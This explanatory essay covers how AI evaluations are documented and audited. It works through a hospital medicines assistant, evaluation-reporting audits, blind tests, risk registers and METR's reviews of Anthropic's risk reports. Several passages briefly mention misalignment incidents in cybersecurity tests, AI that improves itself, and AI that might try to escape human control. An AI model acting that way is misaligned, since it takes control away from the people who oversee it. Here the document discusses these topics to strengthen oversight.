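The hospital's evaluators might have written, "An assistant that guesses will outscore one that refers the nurse to a pharmacist, because referrals count as wrong." Writing this down would probably have made the team reconsider deleting the instruction to refer.

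### Who chose and paid the evaluators

Staufer and colleagues also scored 20 evaluation reports on leading models, published between October 2023 and February 2025, against their template. They rated each part from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it. They averaged only 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for integrity, which covers how the evaluators were selected and paid.

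No report scored 2 on either of the last two items, access and integrity. Seven reports gave minimal information about access and 13 gave none, for an average of 0.35. On integrity, three reports gave minimal information and 17 gave none. All three came from model developers (two from Google and one from Cohere). The seven reports by outside evaluators (UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research) all scored zero.

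This is the reverse of what readers need, because a developer's interest in its own results is obvious, but an outsider's has to be disclosed. The zeros aren't evidence of bias, though. Staufer and colleagues scored only what the reports disclosed, so a report that openly stated and justified a lack of outside review would get full marks for review. The sample is also small, and its newest report is almost two years old.

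Missing information about access can hide a risk more directly. An evaluator who finds nothing dangerous after three days with the public version of a chatbot has shown much less than one who finds nothing after three months with the safeguards off. Their reports may look the same if neither describes these conditions.

### From a family of tests to a single number

Most leaderboards list a model, a benchmark and a score. Evaluation Cards gives every score a path with up to five levels, so readers can trace a broad claim to the number behind it.

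| Level | What it is | GPT-5 on mathematics | The hospital assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH | Questions about medicines |
| Composite | A named collection of benchmarks, if there is one | Artificial Analysis | None |
| Benchmark | One test set with its scoring method | MATH-500 | The 500 questions |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced maths | Children's doses |
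| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy | Share of answers with the right dose |

The hospital's risk manager might start at the top with a claim that the assistant is "96% accurate on medicines" and find further down that it is 40% accurate on children's doses. The website only organises published results, so it can break down the average this way only if someone has reported results for each split.

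The path also lets readers distinguish numbers that share a name, such as the assistant's 96% for doses alone and 89% for doses with warnings, because their paths end in different metrics. On a leaderboard, these numbers could look like a disagreement between two evaluators.

The software treats averages similarly. One record in the collection has GPT-4o's scores on five benchmarks and their mean. The software labels the mean as a summary, shows it with the collection it belongs to and leaves it out of wider rankings.

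### Four warning signals

The website also calculates four signals that warn readers about weaknesses in the reporting.

*Reproducibility* concerns the settings another team would need to repeat the test. For most tests, the paper requires only the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. For agents, it also requires the testing software, the plan of the evaluation and its limits. If any of these is missing, the result gets a flag.

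*Completeness* is the filled share of a form with 28 fields:

completeness = (sum of the 28 field scores) / 28

A simple field scores 0 or 1. A field with four parts, two of them filled, scores 0.5.

*Provenance* shows whether a score comes from the model's developer, someone else or both working together, and whether anyone else has reported it. It also shows risk categories associated with the benchmark.

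*Comparability* applies when there are at least two scores for the same model, benchmark and metric. The software flags them if

(highest score − lowest score) / (range of the metric's scale) > 0.05

On a scale from 0 to 100, the software flags the difference between scores of 84 and 90, but not between 86 and 90. It compares scores between different settings and between different reporters.

The reproducibility check was rather weak, and the project has since extended it. The EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* lists eight items: sampling settings, reasoning budget, answer length, testing software, its version, the handling of long contexts, the test set and the number of attempts. Some apply only to certain tests, such as tests of agents. The new check is more lenient in one respect, because a team can satisfy the first item by reporting any one sampling setting, even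 without the temperature.

Neither version requires evaluators to disclose the wording of the prompt, so the hospital's evaluators could pass every check without revealing that their system prompt lacked the hospital's two-sentence limit. If no flag appears, the evaluators have disclosed certain settings, but a second team may still need to ask for more.

### What an empty field means

On its website, the EvalEval Coalition, a group of more than 500 people, treats every published evaluation as a claim and every empty field as "a claim not made". According to the coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, the project never estimates a missing value. If a developer publishes no result on a safety benchmark, the field stays empty and publicly visible.

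This is a good rule, because readers otherwise tend to fill a gap with whatever they already believe about the developer. But EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart* goes further and describes an undisclosed detail as a claim "deliberately" not made. An empty field can't show what anyone intended. If the hospital finds nothing next to "Spanish", there are at least four possible reasons:

- the question doesn't apply, because the developer doesn't offer the assistant in Spanish;
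- nobody tested it in Spanish;
- someone tested it and is withholding the result;
- someone published the result in a document that the website's software never read.

The hospital should respond differently to each case. In the second it needs a new test, in the third it should ask the developer pointed questions, and in the fourth it only has to find the document.

Dhar and colleagues' sample card for a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, lists 63 languages and 11 benchmark scores. The entry under "metric" is "N.A" for six of the scores, and so is every entry under safety evaluations and external risk assessments. A reader can quickly see that safety results are missing from the one-page form, but can't tell from these entries whether anyone ran such tests. Gipiškis and Kurasova's template requires a brief justification for each "N/A", which would take one line and clear up most of these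 cases.

### The audit of 635 benchmarks

*Evaluation Cards* applies the four signals to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. (The abstract gives 101,843 results and the main text 101,955, and the website's guide from the same month lists 632 benchmarks and 31 organisations, but these differences are too small to matter here.)

| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
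| 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic field needed to repeat the test | 48,698 of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| The median benchmark was 10.7% complete | 635 benchmarks, 28 fields each |
| 98.2% of pairs of a model and a benchmark had only one reporter | 49,865 pairs |
| 51.9% of comparable groups differed by more than 5% of the scale | 94 of 181 groups |

The first finding holds up fairly well. Answer length was missing for 95.6% of combinations and temperature for 93.9%. For agent benchmarks, the evaluation's plan and limits were always missing. Developers left out more than outsiders did. In 180 cases where both had reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

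Still, "missing" only means missing from this collection. Software copied many of the scores from leaderboards, and a developer may have given the temperature in a report that the software did not process. In that case the developer is less to blame, though readers who rely on the leaderboard still don't have the temperature.

The second finding is much weaker than it looks, because a completeness of 10.7%, or three fields out of 28, doesn't show that a benchmark's creators documented almost nothing. The descriptions on the website come from a program, Auto-BenchmarkCards, which had covered only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, the 64 with such a description averaged 93%, and the others averaged 11%. In practice 93%, or 26 fields, is the maximum, because no benchmark had either of the other two (a link to a preregistration and a note on whether anyone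 still maintains the benchmark).

The measure therefore seems to depend mainly on whether the program has processed a benchmark. If the pattern for GPT-5 is typical, the program would need to describe only 107 more benchmarks to raise the median from 11% to about 93%, even if creators published nothing more. Some benchmarks may lack a description because their creators published too little for the program to use. Even so, the median is very weak evidence of how well a typical benchmark's creators document their work.

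A high documentation score doesn't mean that a test's results can be repeated, either. The documentation for MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, covers 26 of the 28 fields, but 98% of the 5,079 results on it were reported without a setting needed to repeat them.

Most of the lone reporters in the third finding were outsiders, not developers evaluating their own models. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. When a result has only one reporter, whoever it is, nobody can notice a mistake by comparing two scores.

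The fourth finding rests on a tiny part of the collection. About 900 model-benchmark pairs had more than one reporter, and the software flagged a disagreement in only 7.2% of them. The 51.9% figure applies to 181 groups in which several organisations had scores on the same metric. The paper includes both percentages, which give very different impressions when quoted alone.

The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance. On a test with 30 questions, a difference of two answers between two models, or between two runs of one model, is 6.7 percentage points. Because the formula uses the highest and lowest scores, a group with more reporters is more likely to be flagged.

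Other disagreements may arise because the software misidentifies a model, benchmark or metric. It has to match different names for the same thing, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4". In a check of 200 names of each type, it was right for 98.3% of models, 77.4% of benchmarks and 86.7% of metrics. If these errors were independent, about two-thirds of results would have all three names right, though the software probably does better on common names. In one flagged case, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

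Some of the disagreement is probably genuine. Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500 ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. That gap is far too large to be due to chance on a 500-question test, and the paper attributes such differences to how the organisations set up their tests. A buyer who had seen only one of the scores would have had no reason to doubt it.

### Why forms go unfilled

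Filling in a form takes authors effort, and most of the benefit goes to other people. *Evaluation Cards* attributes the poor uptake of earlier forms to this effort, much of which repeats what a team has already written in a model card or paper. It proposes having software collect as much of the information as possible. Auto-BenchmarkCards gathers text from papers, data catalogues and Hugging Face pages, uses a language model to turn it into a structured description, and checks the facts against the sources. A related project, Every Eval Ever, converts the output of common testing software, such as Inspect, into a standard record. Evaluators who use such software can publish many of the settings with little extra work.

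Automatic extraction has three weaknesses. The fact-checking step tests whether statements are accurate, but not whether the description includes the most important facts. A description of the hospital's test could truthfully mention a few spelling mistakes and omit the lack of questions about children. Software also can't extract what nobody wrote down, which is why the preregistration field was empty for all 635 benchmarks. And if a program fills in the form, authors can't notice problems while writing the answers.

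Gipiškis and Kurasova sensibly suggest having a language model extract plain facts, such as the name of a metric and the link to its code, and leaving the fields that need judgement, such as gaming risk and known failures, to the author. They also want conferences to have reviewers check that authors have filled in the important fields. Authors would then have a reason to fill them in, because reviewers can reject their papers.

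Developers could add much of the missing information with very little work. The EvalEval Coalition estimates that only about 3% of scores have complete documentation of the test's settings, and it mostly advises developers to publish things they already have, such as the version of the testing software, the sampling settings and a link to the code.

### Four reasons to leave something out

An evaluator can also have a good reason to leave a field empty. The AAIMES Network's guidance on disclosure, written by Canada's AI institute, makes openness the default but allows for some things that evaluators have to withhold.

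The first reason to withhold information is contamination. According to the guidance, evaluators can reduce it substantially only by withholding a large proportion of a test set. The second is misuse. A test of whether a model can help someone build a chemical weapon may need detailed questions with correct answers, which would also help a reader who wanted to build one. A full account of how testers got around a model's safeguards would likewise show readers how to do the same.

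Gaming differs from contamination because the developer doesn't need to see the questions. If the hospital announces that it scores only the dose, a developer can train its assistant to state doses briefly and confidently, which will raise the score but remove the warnings.

The fourth reason is confidentiality. Developers want to protect a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), because anyone with a copy can run the model. Patients want their records protected, and evaluators may not want their names attached to a report on a powerful company. Staufer and colleagues suggest describing the evaluators' backgrounds as a group, without names. They also point to redaction as a well-tested way to protect sensitive details in general.

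### Three levels of access

The guidance recommends deciding separately what to disclose to each of three audiences. The example in the table is a test with 200 questions about making toxins.

| Audience | What it should receive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Enough to understand the result, and nothing that helps with misuse | How the evaluators wrote and checked the questions, the score with its uncertainty, and an invented harmless question |
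| Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent oversight bodies | More sensitive information, under suitable controls | The questions and answers, after vetting the people who will see them |
| The developer | Detailed findings, including vulnerabilities | The requests that got past the safeguards, and the model's replies |

When evaluators can't share the data, they should share how they created and validated it, along with a general description of its contents and perhaps some artificial examples. Suppose they report that two chemists wrote the 200 questions, a third answered them without seeing the key, and the three disagreed on 12. Even if readers never see the questions, they would know that qualified people checked the test and that perhaps 6% of it is doubtful.

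The three levels cannot simply be ranked from least to most access, because the developer needs the most detail about failures to repair them but could also train on the questions. If evaluators show the developer a question that its model got wrong, the developer can fix that answer, and the question loses its value as a test. One solution is to reserve some questions to show developers and replace them after each round.

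### Blind tests

Two programmes that started in 2026 try to keep test questions secret without leaving the developer in charge of the test.

The first is NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, or AITE, launched in July. Outside organisations supply unpublished datasets with a task for each, developers supply models, and NIST runs the models on a closed system. The three initial tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. Participation is voluntary, and the programme began with results from a single model. NIST (2026) hopes to have hundreds of tasks eventually. It will publish each model's name and scores, with the dataset, task, metric and uncertainty.

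A developer has to trust NIST with its model. In August, Google piloted an arrangement in which neither the developer nor the evaluator has to hand anything over in readable form. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how Google's model runs on the evaluator's prompts inside a protected part of a computer. Cryptographic checks let both sides confirm that the evaluator can't see the weights and Google can't see the prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from an older generation. The organisation AVERI tested it with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, a group that makes benchmarks, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own prompts.

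Google previously relied on contracts and on not logging outside evaluators' prompts. Not logging protects the questions, but then only the evaluator can reread the runs later. An evaluator in a blind test should therefore insist on keeping the model's answers as well as the score.

### Mistakes in secret tests

Cryptographic proof that nobody saw the questions doesn't show that the questions are good. Researchers found problems in 25 of the 50 airline tasks because they could read the tasks, the policy and the answer key. If Sierra had kept the tasks secret, the agents' low scores would have looked like evidence that the agents were bad at the job. Bordes and colleagues note that hidden test sets in general involve the same trade-off, since developers can't train directly on them but other researchers can't easily reproduce the results.

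Secrecy can also extend beyond the test questions. The US government declined to release key documents about its voluntary framework for testing AI, despite an agreement in September with a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without such documents, people outside the government have little basis for judging how good the tests are.

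How serious the worry is depends on why the questions are secret. Questions about toxins will be dangerous for years, so the public may never see them. Contamination is a temporary reason, because the hospital can publish its 500 questions once it has written new ones. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the sealed file before the test, so readers can later confirm it released the same questions it used.

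Someone outside the team should check even a test that has to stay secret. A trusted body could read the questions, mark a sample without seeing the answer key, and publish how many of the official answers it disputes. Publishing that number wouldn't help a cheat or a poisoner. Outsiders also need a way to report results that look wrong. Dhar and colleagues want developers to name the team that handles these reports and publish its deadlines. This is even more useful when critics can't inspect the test themselves.

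None of the four reasons justifies most of the gaps in the 2026 audit. Evaluators can publish the temperature, the maximum answer length, who paid them and how much time they had without revealing a question, a method of attack or anyone's medical history. When they have a reason to withhold something, they can write "withheld", give the reason and name a body that has seen the information, so that readers don't mistake a secret result for a test that never took place.

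## Using the record in risk decisions

The hospital's file on its medicines assistant now casts doubt on the 96%. Most of the children's doses were wrong, many answers lacked a warning, and the hospital's own prompt makes the lack of warnings worse. The file alone can't stop anyone from using the assistant, so someone with the power to delay or limit its use has to look at the evidence before deciding whether to switch it on.

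Organisations often connect evidence to decisions with a *risk register*, a table that lists the evidence, the decision and who is responsible for each risk. MEASURE 1 in NIST's Playbook covers most of what an entry needs. It recommends that organisations choose metrics for their most significant risks first and document the risks they will not or cannot measure. They should then regularly check whether the metrics still work, and involve people who did not build the system. Like MEASURE 2.1, this guidance is voluntary.

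### A test for each risk, and a reason for each gap

NIST expects an organisation to list its risks before it chooses its measurements, although a ready-made test is easier to find than a good list of risks. The hospital's evaluators measured doses because they had an answer key for them. If they had first listed the risk of a child getting ten times the right dose, they would have noticed that 25 questions about children were too few. Listing the risk of a nurse missing a dangerous interaction would also have shown them that their scoring rule couldn't help with that risk, because it ignored warnings.

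Once the team has written a risk beside each test, it will find some risks that have no test. NIST asks the team to justify each gap, and the reason determines what the hospital can do next. If only one pharmacist was available, the hospital can pay for another. If nobody knows how to measure whether nurses will stop checking the answers after a year, money won't help much, and the hospital needs a safeguard that works without the measurement, such as keeping the pharmacists' routine checks. If the developer refused to allow a test, the hospital can buy from someone else.

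A compulsory field for known but unmeasured dangers slightly weakens people's motive to leave them out of the file. A manager who wants to hide a danger has to write "none" and sign a false statement, rather than just omit a line.

### Thresholds

NIST also asks organisations to say in advance what they will do if a system exceeds its acceptable limits. The hospital set its original threshold of 95% without specifying such an action or how to treat a result close to the limit.

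Suppose the hospital plans a second test with 300 new questions about children, and wants fewer than 5% of the assistant's answers to be unsafe. If it allows 15 unsafe answers, which is 5% of 300, an assistant with a true unsafe rate of exactly 5% would pass more than half the time. If it allows only eight, that assistant would pass about 3% of the time, and one with a true rate of 2% would pass about 85% of the time. With a stricter limit, the hospital would reject more good assistants, so it has to weigh that risk against the risk of accepting an unsafe one.

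Thresholds for dangerous abilities are harder to write. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* criticises OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself, arguing that it triggers too late, relies on indicators that nobody can measure and contains a loophole. It proposes that developers halt when a model's *time horizon* passes two months, as judged by an independent body. A model with a two-month time horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months. This threshold would be easier to check than a general description of research ability, though evaluators would need many tasks that take people months, which are expensive to create.

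An organisation can also move a threshold after seeing some results. Before its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The Next Web reports that the old version covered AI that could "significantly help" people who want to make such weapons, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to the report, Anthropic's models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

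There can be good reasons for a change like this, since "significantly help" is vague. Anthropic also disclosed the change, so readers can compare the two versions. Reporting the result under both thresholds for at least one round would be better still, because it would show whether the new wording changed the verdict.

### Owners, review dates and triggers

Each entry needs an owner who can restrict the system, so an analyst who can only send a memo is a poor choice. NIST says developers and users should keep "clear and transparent lines of responsibility". The 2026 incidents showed the need for this when an OpenAI team noticed a problem in May and did not escalate it.

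A fixed review date catches slow changes, such as new medicines or nurses relying more on the assistant. Other changes need a review sooner, so the entry should also list the events that reopen it.

An incident is a clear reason to revisit a risk rating. Anthropic reopened its February report after it discovered a gap in its biological weapons filters. The Next Web reports that it also raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", which it attributed to incidents in its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic believed that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but raised the rating to reflect its uncertainty. This seems to me the right policy for any risk register, because an incident involving a risk that experts rated very low is evidence about the rating method as well as the risk.

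The team should reopen the entry after a model update, even if the score goes up. A new version that scores 97% on the same 500 questions makes 15 errors, all of which could be on questions that the old version answered correctly. A team that kept the old version's answers can compare the two versions question by question.

A new use also requires another risk review, because the old test may not cover it. The 500 questions tested what the assistant writes, so they provide no evidence about how it will act as an agent that can open records and draft prescriptions.

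NIST also recommends that, after an error or incident, an organisation ask whether its existing metrics are good enough. If a nurse reports a warning missing from an answer, the hospital should correct the scoring rule as well as the answer, or the next test will miss the same fault.

### The hospital's entry for children's doses

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A nurse harms a child by following a wrong dose or an answer without a necessary warning |
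| Test data | 25 of the 500 questions were about children. The assistant gave the wrong dose for 15 of them (60%, with an interval of 41% to 77%) |
| Metric | The score counted only doses. 35 answers with the right dose lacked a warning, and nobody has counted how many were about children |
| Procedure | The evaluators used their own prompt. With the hospital's two-sentence limit, 120 answers with the right dose lacked a warning |
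| Run logs | The team kept all 500 answers. In 11 of the 15 wrong answers about children, the assistant gave the adult dose |
| Checks on the set-up | A pharmacist confirmed on the live system that the wards use the tested version |
| Developer's report | It has no results for children, and the developer has not said whether it tested them |
| Not measured | Dictated questions (no recordings yet); children's questions in Spanish (too few); how often nurses make dosing errors with and without the assistant (needs a study lasting weeks) |
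| Threshold | In 300 new questions about children, with the prompt the wards will use: no answer that could seriously harm a child, and at most eight unsafe answers. If the assistant fails, it stays blocked. If it passes, a pharmacist checks every answer at first |
| Decision | Blocked for children. On adult wards, nurses may use it for doses only, without the two-sentence limit, and look up warnings in the usual reference work |
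| Owner | The chief pharmacist, who can switch the assistant off |
| Outside reader | A children's nurse who had no part in choosing or testing it |
| Next review | 1 March 2027, or immediately after a reported error, a change of model or prompt, or a new use |

The 96% is above the hospital's 95% threshold, so the hospital would approve the assistant for every ward based on that figure alone. Based on the full entry, the hospital blocks the assistant for children and restricts it for adults.

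The restriction for adults follows from combining two parts of the file. The assistant gave the right dose for 470 of the 475 adult questions (98.9%). Only ten of its answers about children had the right dose, so at most ten of the 35 answers without a warning can be about children. At least 25 must be about adults, which leaves at most 445 safe adult answers (93.7%). With the hospital's prompt, the figure would be about 75%. The assistant's adult answers therefore fall short of the hospital's threshold once warnings count.

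Passing the new threshold is still weak evidence about rare disasters. Even if none of the 300 answers is dangerous, the true rate could be as high as 1%. If nurses ask 20 questions about children a day, that would be one dangerous answer every five days, so the entry requires a pharmacist to check the answers even after a pass. These checks also extend the test, and after about 3,000 answers (150 days) without a dangerous one, the upper limit would fall to 0.1%.

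### Readers from outside the team

In the last part of MEASURE 1, NIST asks for regular assessments by independent assessors or by internal experts who were not front-line developers. It also wants organisations to check whether their testers have an incentive to find risks and enough independence and standing.

Banks received similar advice as early as 2011, when the Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7, its guidance on the models banks use for tasks such as pricing loans. The Federal Reserve asked for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who can get things changed, and said this depends on incentives, competence and influence. It also asked banks to review each model at least once a year and to document it well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand its limitations. In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance that does not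 cover generative AI or AI agents.

The children's nurse in the hospital's entry has the competence and probably the incentive to raise objections, but she may lack influence. The hospital could therefore require the chief pharmacist to answer her objections in writing before approving anything.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic had a copy of its Mythos 5 model review a draft of its August report. Anthropic gave the model access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything. After a 24-minute review, the model called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them along with the criticised section.

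A model is hardly independent when it reviews its developer's assessment of it. But it can read far more than a person in the same time, and people can check specific criticisms like these. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also demand an outside review of the reports, but had not done so by mid-August.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of these practices compulsory for companies that supply *high-risk* systems. These include AI used in hiring, lending and many medical devices, and may well include an assistant that advises nurses on doses. Article 9 requires suppliers to define metrics and probabilistic thresholds, then test the system against them. Under Annex IV, the technical documentation must cover the test procedures, the metrics and the main characteristics of the test data, and must include "test logs and all test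 reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". Suppliers must keep this documentation for ten years.

These duties were due to apply to uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they agreed to move the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

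The supplier has to show the technical documentation to regulators on request, but not to customers. A hospital receives instructions for use, which must state the system's accuracy, the metric used to measure it and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups. The hospital might learn about the children's doses but not get the logs. If it wants the logs, it should ask for them in the contract.

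Developers of general-purpose models, such as the one the assistant is built on, have had separate duties since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice describes how they can comply. Under the code, evaluations of the most capable models should be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. The hospital's first test was reproducible, but it was not externally valid because it used the wrong prompt.

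### METR and Anthropic's risk reports

Outside readers can find weaknesses in the evidence behind a risk report, as METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports show. Anthropic's February 2026 report concluded that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to be informative, so the conclusion depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

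The mistake was small but not trivial, since one answer is 6% of a sample of 16. METR agreed with the conclusion largely because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report. A conclusion can be correct even when the record behind it is poor, so an organisation that checks only whether its conclusions were right may not notice problems in its records until it reaches a wrong conclusion.

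The August report had a more important problem. The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

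METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the public report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had by 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

"Not yet by a factor of 2" accurately summarized the central estimate but left out how close and how uncertain it was. The hospital would make the same mistake if it reported "fewer than 5% unsafe" after finding 14 unsafe answers in 300. For an early warning threshold, the upper end of the plausible range matters more than the middle, because a company that waits until it is sure will get the warning late.

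METR also made its own estimate for October. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though Brinsa reports that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the assessment that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

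### Access and redaction

The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Brinsa quotes METR's view that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

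Redaction removed less from earlier reviews. METR judged the redactions justified on balance in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The next broad exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Review | What METR worked from | What the companies removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | The risk report with and without redactions, and other material | Some passages, with good reason on balance |
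| Four companies, early 2026 | Material from the four companies | Nothing further that was important to the conclusions, except where the report says so |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Nothing |
| Research speed, November 2026 | Internal metrics, scores of unreleased models and staff interviews | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

Jurkovic and colleagues note that Anthropic could have vetoed their October review entirely, yet it made no redactions, so its formal powers don't explain the pattern. A more likely explanation is that assessors with more access see more secrets, so there is more to remove. Deeper access can therefore make the conclusions better founded but harder for others to check.

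On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving METR closer access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant, so it lets outsiders examine the information and publish their reasoning. The update also says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company. Six METR employees now have workspace, equipment and internal tools at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can still require them to redact some sensitive findings but can't veto their conclusions.

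For the November assessment, Anthropic could also decline individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, who argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Redactions make it hard for a second team to repeat the work.

Perhaps the most useful term in the November agreement let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. If METR hadn't had this right, readers could have mistaken the published evidence for all the evidence.

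### Filed records and used records

Documentation could become a compliance exercise in which staff fill in the fields, a manager signs, and the system goes into use on the day the company had already planned. The law can encourage this, because a supplier can satisfy a requirement for dated and signed test reports even if nobody reads them. A pharmacist who spends a week on forms also has less time to read the system's answers.

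Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that outside auditors may only be able to confirm that a company followed its own procedure. This is because AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could clearly verify or falsify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

The second problem is hard to solve for loss of control but much easier for the hospital. Another pharmacist can check the claim "at most eight unsafe answers in these 300" in a few days, whereas "the assistant is safe for children" is too vague to audit.

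The hospital also has less work if it keeps full entries only for a handful of serious risks. MEASURE 1 tells organisations to start with the most significant risks, and a minor problem such as a spelling mistake in an answer doesn't need an owner and an outside reader. Even a file that staff wrote only for an inspector can be useful later if it includes the raw answers.

A few signs suggest that people use a register:

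- Some entries have led to a delay, a restriction or a refusal. If every system passed, either the hospital is very good at choosing systems or the register isn't affecting its choices.
- Entries have later dates on them, with changes by people other than the original author.
- Some items have moved from "not measured" to "measured" because somebody paid for the test.
- The file contains a disagreement and the owner's answer to it.
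- The owner can say, without opening the file, which result would make them switch the system off.

The last sign is the easiest to check and the hardest to fake. An organisation can backdate a review or invent a disagreement, but a chief pharmacist who has never thought about the threshold will struggle to name it when a nurse asks.
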